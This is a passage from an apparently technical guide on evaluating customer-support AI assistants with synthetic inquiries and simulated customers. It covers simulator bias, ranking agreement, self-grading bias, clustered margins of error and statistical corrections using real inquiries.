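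The 14-point difference is the largest among 31 simulators, so a team should expect a smaller one from a typical simulator. Zhou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the average absolute difference in success rate within each difficulty level. The median simulator differed from people by about 12 points. But two groups of people differed from each other by about 8 points, so much of the 12-point difference would remain even with a perfect simulator.

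Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human instead understated reliability, with success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. One model, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A simulator that departs from its assigned goal makes the assistant look worse than it is, as does a paraphrase that changes the original meaning.

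In a small trial, instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. The new instructions were to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, up from 7%, while people did so in 6%. The average gap between its success rates and people's rose from 18 to 29 points.

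Participants in the study also rated each conversation themselves, which provides evidence about whether the program scored fairly. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures (about 127 of 180) to be successful, and 33% of those it had marked as successes (about 104 of 315) to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program's scores and the participants' ratings therefore differed on nearly half of the conversations. Two scoring methods can differ this much on which customers the assistant helped and still give similar totals. If all the other conversations that passed count as successes, the participants' ratings give an overall success rate of about 68%, compared with the program's 63.6%.

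The participants' judgments weren't always right. A customer can't see the company's records, so they may leave happy even though the assistant changed the wrong order. In some of the successes that participants rejected, the assistant may have been right to refuse a request that company policy didn't allow.

### Hard tasks and moderate tasks

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers understated an assistant's reliability on some tasks and overstated it on others. They ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both the assistant and the simulated customer, and chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. About 220 people in the United States then each played the customer in four of the 18 tasks. With people, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always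 failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on those where its success rate with the simulator had been 60%.

The result for the hardest tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulator's results decided which tasks counted as hardest, and their 0% success rate could only stay the same or rise in a retest. The simulator probably failed some of them by chance, since a task that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵). A second set of simulated conversations would probably include some successes on these tasks, and comparing people with that set would show how much of the 30.8% is a real difference.

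Luck is a less likely explanation for the fall from 60% to 39.0%. The assistant averaged 67.8% with this simulator across all the shop tasks, so repeating the 60% tasks with the simulator would, if anything, have raised their score slightly. But there were only three of these tasks, and one unusual task could account for much of the fall.

Across all 18 tasks, the simulated success rate was 50.0%, which follows from choosing equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level. With people, it was 45.2%. Among White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, it was 50.6%, but the average error within difficulty levels was 11.7 points. The overall rates were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so the simulated rate would be wrong for a shop whose customers mostly bring moderately difficult tasks. Among Black participants who mostly spoke African American English,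 the success rate was 39.4%, more than 10 points below the simulated rate.

The simulated success rate also depends on which model plays the customer and how it is instructed. With the same assistant on all the shop tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use fewer polite phrases, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, although some would probably have moved in any repeat of five runs.

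The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. With simulated customers, the assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the assistant was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. A team that studied only the simulated failures would therefore pay too little attention to customers who misunderstand a question or forget to mention something.

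But people playing a part also make mistakes that real customers wouldn't. One task asks the customer to split a payment between two cards, then lists three alternatives to try in order if that isn't possible. A participant reading this for the first time may skip a step, while a customer with a real problem knows what they want. Such mistakes would make success rates lower with participants than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the part badly, which may have removed some of the confused or careless behaviour that real customers show. The difference between simulators and real customers could therefore be smaller or larger than either study measured.

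Companies with live assistants could check whether synthetic tests overstate or understate reliability by comparing the same measure in simulation and in service, but published results usually compare changes. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that versions of an assistant that improved more in simulation also improved more with live customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that an assistant at the bank Nubank unnecessarily transferred simulated customers in 22.4% of conversations in its first version and 16.0% in the version chosen for live testing. The live results cover other measures, including customer satisfaction, so they don't show whether the rate for real customers was also 16.0%. If a simulator made every version look 14 points better than it was, simulated and live improvements would still correlate perfectly.

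## Choosing between systems and settings on a synthetic test

A team choosing between two versions of its assistant may not mind if a test overstates both scores by 14 points, as long as the better version still scores higher. This common defence of synthetic tests depends on the error being about the same for every version.

Suppose the furniture shop is comparing versions A and B, which would resolve 70% and 66% of real inquiries. If the synthetic test adds 14 points to each, they score 84% and 80%, and the shop correctly chooses A. If it adds 8 points to A and 14 to B, they score 78% and 80%, and the shop chooses the worse version. In general, let r be a version's score on real inquiries and b the number of points that the synthetic test adds. When A is the better version, the test puts it first only if

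b(B) − b(A) < r(A) − r(B).

In the example, the errors differ by 6 points, which is enough to reverse a lead of 4 points but not one of 20. A synthetic test can therefore be useful for eliminating bad versions even if it is unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

The errors are most likely to differ when the versions respond differently to wording. For example, BM25 dropped from third to sixth when Venugopal and colleagues reduced the shared wording in their patent questions.

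### How to compare two rankings

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems. If S is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and R the number that they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (S − R) / (S + R).

Four versions make six pairs. Suppose their true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D.

| Order on the synthetic test | Reversed pairs | τ | Version the shop would choose |
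|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 1 | The best |
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 0.67 | The best |
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.67 | The second best |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 0 | The worst |
| D, C, B, A | 6 | −1 | The worst |

The second and third rows have the same tau, but only the third leads to a wrong choice. Tau also doesn't measure the size of the differences, so the shop can't tell from it whether choosing B loses half a point or ten points.

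With so few versions, a high tau can easily be luck. Four versions have 24 possible orders. One gives a tau of 1 and three give 0.67, so a random order reaches at least 0.67 one time in six. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten is reversed.

### Search settings and language models at Pegasystems

Van Elburg and colleagues tested the defence directly, using four collections of documents. Two came with the public question sets SQuAD, which has short factual questions about Wikipedia articles, and ASQA, which has ambiguous questions that need longer answers. The other two belonged to assistants that Pegasystems uses internally, one for the documentation of its product Launchpad and one for sales material. The researchers took 94 and 99 real questions from these assistants and 100 from each public set. For each collection, GPT-4o also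 wrote 100 questions with answers based on a sample of 20 to 50 documents.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers and only the search settings changed. The assistant received one chunk, up to five, up to ten, or always ten, however poorly they matched the question. Scores were higher on the synthetic questions throughout, but the rankings of the four settings mostly agreed with those on human questions. The table gives the average tau across the four collections. The collections have 24 pairs of settings in total, so the average also shows roughly how many pairs were ranked in the opposite order on synthetic and human questions.

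| Measure | What it compares | Average τ | Reversed pairs out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences in the answer and the reference | 0.84 | About 2 |
| ROUGE | Also wording, but with more weight on how much of the reference appears | 0.67 | About 4 |
| Semantic similarity | Embeddings of the answer and the reference | 0.67 | About 4 |
| Context precision | How near the top the relevant chunks are | 0.08 | About 11 |

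Context precision on the synthetic questions was hardly better than chance for choosing between settings. All four settings scored high because the first chunk usually contained the answer. On most of the human sets, the one-chunk setting was clearly worse because the first chunk often wasn't enough. A team that looked only at context precision on synthetic questions would have missed the main weakness of retrieving a single chunk.

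The agreement on the other measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the settings mostly form a series in which the model gets more and more text, and more text usually gave better answers on both kinds of question. The experiment shows that synthetic questions can reveal this trend, but it didn't compare keyword with dense retrieval or one embedding model with another. Van Elburg and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because they were ranking so few systems.

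Other studies give mixed results on such choices. Cohen and colleagues report that dense retrieval beat BM25 at Wix on both real and generated inquiries, but its lead in context recall was 8 points on the real ones and only 2 on the generated ones. A team that tested only on generated inquiries might have decided that dense retrieval wasn't worth the extra cost. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* reports that in Warsaw, the hybrid search that came first on generated questions was no better than dense search alone on students' questions and took 1.7 times as long.

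The second experiment at Pegasystems used the same search throughout and compared five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The Llama model was missing for the sales documents because Pegasystems had removed it from its platform. This time the synthetic and human rankings often disagreed. For several combinations of measure and collection, tau was low or negative, meaning that the synthetic ranking had little relation to the human one and in some cases reversed it. Other combinations showed moderate to strong agreement, with no general pattern.

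The disagreement also appeared in faithfulness and answer relevance, which don't use the reference answer, so differences between the reference answers can't be the whole cause. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, and that questions written by GPT-4o may have favored GPT-4o when it was one of the candidates. Separating these explanations would require a second set of questions written by another company's model.

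Chance may also have played a part. With about 100 questions in each set, two models of similar quality could swap ranks even between two samples of real questions. The researchers could estimate the effect of chance by splitting the human questions in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves. The human sets from the internal assistants may also favour models that write like the one behind those assistants, because the reference answers are the assistants' own replies, corrected by an expert.

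Wix's results for four language models show the same problem on customer support questions. The scores below are for dense retrieval, and GPT-4o graded how well each answer matched the reference.

| Language model | Real inquiries | Generated questions | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

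Claude falls from second place on the real inquiries to last on the generated questions, which reverses two of the six pairs and gives a tau of 0.33. Its 3-point lead over GPT-4o mini on 200 real inquiries could be due to chance. But the four models finished in the same order on those inquiries with BM25 as the retriever, while the order of the last three on the generated questions depended on the retriever.

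GPT-4o ranks first on both sets, but it also graded the answers on both and wrote the generated questions. When answers are scored by the number of words they share with the reference answer, Gemini ranks first on both sets and GPT-4o ranks last on the real inquiries. The choice of measure therefore affected which system came first more than the choice of questions did.

### The Danish National Encyclopedia

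*The Coverage Illusion* describes an assistant that answers from the roughly 240,000 articles of the Danish National Encyclopedia and declines to answer when its search finds no source. The researchers wanted to know when a language model should rework a query before the search, since reworking slows the assistant. They compared five search methods on 1,000 real queries from the site's logs and on three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first synthetic set from articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote each question twice, once as keywords and once as a conversational question.

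Of the five methods, hybrid search and HyDE matter most here. Hybrid search merges keyword and dense results without using a language model. HyDE uses a language model to write an imaginary answer to the query, then searches for passages that resemble that answer.

The paper's main claim is that over 90% of the synthetic queries appeared to need a language model's help, while only 27.8% of real queries did. The two percentages measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search returned no source. The paper doesn't give a matching calculation for the 90%. The closest figure in its results is the 93% to 95% of synthetic queries for which methods with a language model found a source, and that includes all the queries for which hybrid search would also have found one.

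A fair comparison is possible because an appendix shows that hybrid search answered between 623 and 794 of the 1,000 queries in each of the four sets. It answered 722 of the real queries, so both ends of the range must come from synthetic sets. Hybrid search therefore found nothing for 27.8% of real queries and for between 21% and 38% of synthetic ones, depending on the set, which means it found nothing less often on at least one synthetic set than on the real queries.

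Even the 27.8% is only a rough measure of need. Among the 722 real queries that hybrid search answered, HyDE led to a better answer in 19.3% of cases and a worse one in 21.2%. HyDE also found no source for 13.6% of real queries.

The synthetic sets could still mislead a team, because their errors weren't the same for every method. The table shows the share of queries for which each method found a source. The keyword figures are estimates based on the reported 32.9-point gap and the ranges in the appendix.

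| | Real queries | Synthetic keywords | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid search | 72.2% | About 62% | About 10 points too low |
| HyDE | 86.4% | About 95% | About 9 points too high |
| HyDE's lead | 14.2 points | 32.9 points | About 19 points too large |

A synthetic query like "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" describes the subject in several broader terms, while a bare topic like "Human anatomy" only names it. A language model can turn those broader terms into a passage that resembles the article.

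HyDE finds more sources on both sets, so a team comparing only these two methods would choose HyDE whichever set it used. But the researchers also tested a cascade, which starts with hybrid search and uses a language model only if the search finds nothing. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and every query without a source received a 1.

| Query set | Cascade | HyDE for every query |
|---|---|---|
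| Real queries | 4.084 | 3.944 |
| Synthetic, conversational | 4.620 | 4.610 |
| Synthetic, as GPT-5.2 wrote them | 4.559 | 4.607 |
| Synthetic, keywords | 4.471 | 4.610 |

On real queries, the cascade gave better answers than using HyDE for every query and took 31.8% less time. A team that relied on the synthetic keywords would have chosen HyDE for every query.

The keyword set was the most misleading of the three, even though it was the only one as short as the real queries (an average of 6.5 words, compared with 7.0). A test set can therefore match the length of real inquiries and still lead to the wrong choice of system. A team without real queries could still have noticed that its synthetic sets disagreed, which suggests that the choice depends on how people word their queries. Agreement between synthetic sets would be less informative, since they could all share the same error.

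The result may not carry over to customer support. Unlike people looking up a subject in an encyclopedia, customers often describe a problem without knowing what it's called, and a language model may help more with that. The test also gives every unanswered query a 1, which makes finding any source at all very important. An assistant that asked a clarifying question would deserve a different score.

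### When the same model writes, answers and grades

A language model can write the test questions, answer them as part of an assistant, or grade the answers. If the same model or closely related models do more than one of these jobs, one candidate may gain points that the others don't.

Search researchers began looking for this problem with older models. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), whose first author is Hossein Rahmani, compared 31 search systems on real queries and on queries written by GPT-4 and an earlier model called T5. All types of system scored higher on the synthetic queries. When people judged which passages were relevant, the system rankings on real and synthetic queries had a tau of 0.815, so about 9% of system pairs were ranked in the opposite order. Systems built on the same model that wrote the queries had little or no advantage. *SynDL* (2024),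 which describes a larger collection with relevance judgments by GPT-4, reported a similar tau of 0.857 and found that GPT-based systems did not rank higher.

The 2024 study also tested a rule that counted only the passage the model had used to write the query as relevant. Tau then fell to 0.157, meaning about 42% of pairs changed places, close to the 50% expected by chance. Many web passages can answer the same query, and this rule counts only one of them. A company's help centre has fewer duplicate articles, so the effect there is probably smaller. But teams that calculate Hit@k on a document-generated set often use the same rule, and they could check some misses by hand before trusting the ranking.

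A later paper with the same first author, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, did find some bias towards GPT-based systems. It separated the effect of GPT-4's grading on all systems from its extra effect on GPT-based ones. Grading by GPT-4 instead of people raised nDCG by an estimated 0.207 for systems that used neither GPT nor T5, other things being equal. The additional gain for GPT-based systems was 0.018, too small to distinguish from zero. On mean average precision, another measure of how well a system ranks relevant passages, the general gain was 0.069 and the extra gain was 0.032, which was statistically significant.

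Measured by nDCG, most of the error was therefore common to all the systems, which helps explain why the paper found a greater effect on scores than on rankings. *STCALIR* (2026), which describes a collection for searching Algerian law, gives the range of tau in the later analysis as 0.72 to 0.91, which means that between 5% and 14% of pairs were reversed. The evidence on the effect of who wrote the queries is weaker than the evidence on grading. The paper reports that GPT-4's queries favoured GPT-based systems, but it bases this on plots of only 18 such queries and didn't test the effect in its statistical model. All of the data come from one collection.

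A language model's style probably matters more when the model writes the whole answer than when it only helps rank passages. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, translated all the texts, and graded the translations. In translation from four less common languages into English, each model ranked first on its own test.

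To find out how much of this came from writing the texts, Xu and colleagues replaced the grading model with a separate program for scoring translations. The table shows how many places higher, out of three, each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

| Model | Wrote and graded the test | Only wrote the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
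| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.12 |

GPT-4.1 had most of the advantage even when it only wrote the texts, so using a different judge would not have removed it. In languages such as Aymara and Bemba, the models wrote repetitive texts, each with its own patterns, and Xu and colleagues think that each model handled its own patterns better than the other models did. Selecting the most varied texts reduced the advantage for all three models.

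With open-ended chatbot prompts in English, the advantage was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher. A shop that serves customers in English therefore has less reason to worry than one testing in a language its models write badly. *Silencer* (2025) found that some models scored too low on model-generated benchmarks in general, which would distort a ranking even if none of the candidates had written the test.

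The obvious precaution is to use one company's models to write the questions and another's to grade the answers, and to exclude both companies' models from the candidates. This is difficult when the shop wants to compare models from all the leading companies. It could instead generate two sets of questions with models from different companies and check whether the candidates' ranking changes.

### Which choices need real inquiries

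Most of this evidence concerns test sets generated from documents. Rewordings of real inquiries keep the customers' topics, which removes one reason for a ranking to change, and some evidence suggests that rewording preserves rankings. In *Iterate Until Retrieved*, five ways of storing corrections ranked in the same order on model-written rewordings as on real questions. The 34 language models that Lunardi and colleagues tested also kept nearly the same order on paraphrases, but most of their scores were far apart to begin with.

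The style of the rewordings can still change which system scores best. Alaofi and colleagues found that rewording queries for different kinds of user changed the ranking of search systems. For the query "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea", a dense retriever had an nDCG@10 of 0.35 and BM25 had 0.23. When the query was reworded in the style of a curious child, asking about medicine that "makes me throw up", the dense retriever fell to 0.10 and BM25 to 0.19. A single query can't show which retriever is better for children, but if different styles favor different retrievers, the overall winner will depend on how many rewordings of each style the team includes.

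For the furniture shop, the main question is whether the candidates differ in a way that interacts with the known faults of synthetic inquiries.

| Choice | Is a synthetic set enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a version that is much worse | Usually | Unequal errors are unlikely to hide a large difference |
| How many chunks to retrieve | Often, if the team scores the final answers | Every candidate uses the same retriever and language model |
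| Keyword, dense or hybrid search | No | Each responds differently to length and borrowed terms |
| Whether a language model should rework queries | No | The benefit depends on how customers word their queries |
| Which language model writes the answers | No, unless one is far ahead | Style, the measure and shared authorship can all change the order |
| When to transfer a customer to a person | No, if the questions come from articles | The set leaves out inquiries that the articles can't answer |

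Before launch, the shop may have to make some of the last four choices without real inquiries. If two candidates score similarly on the synthetic test, it can start with the one that is cheaper or easier to replace and keep the other available. Once customers write in, it can run both on the same real inquiries, including those that no article answers, before committing to either.

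## Estimating a failure rate from synthetic and real inquiries

Once the furniture shop has chosen a version of its assistant, the manager wants to know how often it fails. Suppose the shop takes 100 seed inquiries, has a model write ten paraphrases of each, and finds that the assistant answers 900 of the 1,000 paraphrases correctly. The estimated failure rate is 10%. If the 1,000 results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 1.9 points. But each seed inquiry accounts for ten of the results, so the true margin is probably more than twice as wide. Even the wider margin doesn't account for differences between the paraphrases and what customers write.

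### Ten paraphrases of one inquiry

If the shop has no article on missing screws, the assistant will probably fail on all ten paraphrases of an inquiry about them. The shop learns almost nothing new from the tenth failure.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a group are:

ρ = variance between seeds / (variance between seeds + variance within seeds).

The correlation ρ is 1 if paraphrases of the same seed always succeed or fail together, and 0 if their results are no more alike than those of paraphrases of different seeds. With a failure rate of 10% and ρ = 0.6, a paraphrase has a 64% chance of failing if another paraphrase of the same seed has failed (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9).

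The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With m paraphrases of each seed, it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For the shop, this is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The 1,000 results are therefore worth about 1,000 / 6.4 = 156 independent ones, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 156), or 4.7 points.

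One paraphrase of each of the 100 seeds would have given a margin of 5.9 points, so generating and marking 900 more answers reduced it by only 1.2 points. Even unlimited paraphrases of these seeds couldn't reduce it below about 4.6 points. Using more seeds reduces the margin much further, as the table shows for a fixed total of 1,000 paraphrases.

| Seeds | Paraphrases of each | Effective sample | Margin in points |
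|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 2 | 625 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 294 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 156 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 81 | 6.5 |

The 0.6 is an assumption, and published figures vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how grouping related questions affects the standard error on public tests of language models. One of these tests, MGSM, contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, so it is quite similar to a set of paraphrases. Allowing for grouping made its standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. A support assistant may have a higher correlation, because a missing article causes every wording of a question to fail.

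In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.896 for 5,180 questions about machine maintenance, which a program generated from 118 rules written by experts. They conclude that the questions are worth about 130 independent ones, but their other results suggest an effective sample of about 500. The margins of error they calculated with the rule as the unit were 3.2 times as wide as the usual ones, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10.

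A team can calculate the standard error without estimating the correlation. It calculates the success rate for each seed, then divides the standard deviation of these rates by the square root of the number of seeds. If the rates for the shop's 100 seeds have a standard deviation of 24 points, the standard error is 24 / √100 = 2.4 points and the margin is again 4.7 points. This works when every seed has the same number of paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, includes methods for grouped results.

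To compare two versions of an assistant, the team should first calculate the difference between their success rates on each seed. Miller recommends paired comparisons because two versions usually do worse on the same questions. If their results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

Marking the same answers again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature just to make its scores less noisy, since this changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

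### Estimating results for many styles

An average over all the paraphrases can hide a style that works badly. If the shop wrote 200 seeds in 20 styles, it would need 4,000 runs to test every combination. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, offer a cheaper method called PromptEval. They designed it for instruction templates, the standard text that surrounds a test question. It tests a balanced selection of combinations and fits a model in which

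probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is higher for easier templates and β is higher for harder questions. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated how scores varied over 100 templates for about the cost of testing two templates in full.

The shop could treat each style as a template, but the simplest form of the model assumes that a change of style affects the difficulty of every question by the same amount. A typo, however, may be harmless in "delivery" but make a product name unrecognisable. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* adds that people's natural wordings vary much more than the template sets researchers have used to validate such methods. The estimate would also cover only the 20 styles the shop had chosen.

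### A test with no failures

If the assistant answers all 1,000 paraphrases correctly, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. The rule of three is more useful here. If n independent tests produce no failures, the upper 95% limit for the failure rate is about 3/n. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

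The shop should count seeds, so its limit is 3/100 = 3%, not 3/1,000 = 0.3%. It can't use its own results to justify a larger n, because it can't estimate the correlation without any failures. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 seeds with no failures.

The rule is often used in medicine when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. The same question applies to an LLM judge. If the judge misses half of all failures, the shop's limit doubles to 6%.

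*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 40 of the shop's seeds are about refunds and the assistant fails on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate for refunds is 3/40 = 7.5%.

### Weighting topics by real traffic

The calculations so far assume that the seeds are a random sample of real inquiries. If a test covers topics in different proportions from real inquiries, the shop can reweight the results. Suppose it tests the assistant with 50 synthetic questions on each of four topics, all from different seeds.

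| Topic | Success rate | Share of test | Share of real inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 84% | 25% | 45% |
| Returns and refunds | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Assembly | 94% | 25% | 15% |
| Product care | 98% | 25% | 5% |
| **Overall success rate** | | **87%** | **82%** |

The reweighted success rate is 0.45 × 84 + 0.35 × 72 + 0.15 × 94 + 0.05 × 98 = 82%, so the estimated failure rate rises from 13% to 18%. The margin of error also widens, from 4.4 to 6.4 points, because delivery and refunds now have 80% of the weight but only half of the questions. If the shop had known the real shares beforehand, it could have written more questions on those two topics.

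Weighting can change which system looks better. More than half of the questions in *DiagnosticIQ* are about air handling units, the machines that circulate air in large buildings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 76.6% and GPT-5.4 scores 75.3% when every question counts equally, but their scores are 70.8% and 72.1% when every type of machine counts equally. Neither weighting is right for a site with a different mix of machines.

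Reweighting by topic cannot correct for unrealistic wording. If the refund questions borrow terms from the articles, the 72% measured for refunds is too high, and giving refunds more weight doesn't change that. Reweighting also can't correct the mix of questions within a topic, for instance if the test contains mostly simple refund questions and customers mostly ask difficult ones.

Customer needs missing from the test have no measured success rate to include in the weighted average. Suppose 10% of real inquiries fall outside the four topics or have no answer in the knowledge base. Even if the 82% estimate is right for the rest, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 73.8%, if the assistant fails on all of the untested 10%, to 83.8%, if it succeeds on all of them. Narrowing this range requires testing the assistant on inquiries of this kind.

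Reweighting can make an estimate worse if it removes only one of two errors that were cancelling each other out. In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) describe this problem with simulated survey respondents, where errors in the mix of people can offset errors in their answers.

### Correcting the score with real inquiries

The shop can correct for wording by testing real inquiries alongside paraphrases of them. This is mainly useful if it has many other paraphrases whose originals it can no longer use, perhaps because it deletes customers' messages after six months. If it still has the originals and their reference answers, it should test those instead.

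Suppose the shop has 1,000 paraphrases, one for each of 1,000 deleted messages, and the assistant answers 90% of them correctly. The shop then takes a random sample of 200 recent inquiries, writes reference answers, and makes one paraphrase of each with the same model, prompt and filters as before. The assistant's results on the 200 pairs are:

| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong |
|---|---|---|
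| **Real inquiry right** | 158 | 6 |
| **Real inquiry wrong** | 18 | 18 |

The assistant gets 176 paraphrases right (88%) but only 164 real inquiries (82%), so the paraphrases overstate its success rate by 6 points. Subtracting these 6 points from its 90% score on the large synthetic set gives an estimated success rate of 84%, or a failure rate of 16%.

The uncertainty comes from both samples. Each pair's difference is 1 if only the paraphrase succeeds, −1 if only the real inquiry does, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these differences is 24/200 − 0.06² = 0.1164, and the variance of the results on the large set is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The margin for the corrected score is therefore

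1.96 × √(0.1164 / 200 + 0.09 / 1,000) = 0.051, or 5.1 points.

This is disappointing because the 200 real inquiries alone give a margin of 5.3 points. The two results differ in 24 pairs, so the correction is almost as uncertain as the real score.

The shop can do better by giving the synthetic results less weight. Let R be the score on the real inquiries, P the score on their paraphrases, and S the score on the large synthetic set. Then

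estimate = R + λ × (S − P),

where λ = 1 gives the full correction above and λ = 0 ignores the synthetic results. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses an equivalent formula and notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. With λ = 0.5, the shop's estimate is 82 + 0.5 × (90 − 88) = 83%, with a margin of 4.6 points. The 1,000 paraphrases have improved the precision about as much as 70 more real inquiries would have.

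*PPI++* (2023) gives a way to choose the weight from the data. A full correction can produce a wider margin than the real data alone if the synthetic results are a poor guide to the real ones. Grouping makes this more likely. If the shop's large set had been ten paraphrases of each of 100 messages, with a correlation of 0.6, the full correction would have had a margin of 6.7 points.

The shop needs the pairs to calculate the correction. If it instead subtracted the real score from the large synthetic score, it would get a difference of 90 − 82 = 8 points. Subtracting those 8 points from the synthetic score would return the real score of 82%, so the synthetic set would add nothing to the estimate. A document-generated set has no natural pairs, but a team could create some by generating a question from the article that answers each real inquiry.

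Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, also generated each synthetic text from one real text so that the pairs would be correlated. They studied, for example, how expressions of uncertainty affect the perceived politeness of online requests. In the best cases, their method cut the number of human labels needed for the same accuracy by more than half. Estimates from synthetic data alone were badly biased. But they also had a model label the real texts that people hadn't labelled, which the shop can't do with deleted messages. They warn that their guarantees may fail in very small samples, so a team with only 20 or 30 pairs shouldn't trust the calculated margin much.

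The correction also assumes that the 200 recent inquiries cover the same needs, in similar proportions, as the 1,000 deleted messages. If they don't, the shop needs to reweight the large set first. It should also use inquiries that its developers haven't used to improve the assistant, or the correction may be too small. The shop needs to estimate a new correction for each new version of the assistant, because versions can respond differently to the same change in wording.

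### Correcting the judge's marks

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general framework for corrections like this. (Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator.) In their method, a model predicts the outcome for every item in a large sample, and people determine the true outcome for a small one. The estimate is

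average prediction in the large sample − average of (prediction − true outcome) in the small sample.

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2023) uses this method to evaluate retrieval-augmented assistants. The predictions are an LLM judge's marks, and people mark about 150 items. Suppose the judge passes 92% of 1,000 answers. Of the 150 that people also mark, the judge passes 135 and people pass 126, so the judge's pass rate is too high by 9/150, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 92% gives a corrected pass rate of 86%.

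This calculation resembles the shop's but corrects a different error. ARES pairs two marks for the same answer, while the shop pairs two wordings of the same need. ARES corrects the marks but doesn't change the mix of questions. If all 1,000 questions came from help articles, 86% would be a good estimate of the share of those answers people would accept, but not of the share of real inquiries the assistant would resolve.

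The main tests of ARES also don't show whether the questions resemble customers' inquiries, because they measure only the quality of the marking. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect passages and answers to create imaginary systems with known success rates, from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. They then checked whether ARES ranked these systems correctly.

The shop can correct both errors at once by having people mark the answers to the 200 real inquiries while the judge marks the answers to all the paraphrases. The difference within each pair then includes both the effect of the wording and the judge's mistakes. The shop won't know how much each contributes unless people also mark some of the answers to the paraphrases.

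### Checking the estimate in service

After launch, the shop can compare its estimate with what happens to customers. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service assistants in live use, describes a common arrangement in which a new version that passes its offline tests serves some customers while the old version serves the rest. The main measure is customer satisfaction. The team also monitors transfers to staff but doesn't automatically count them as failures, since a transfer is sometimes the right outcome.

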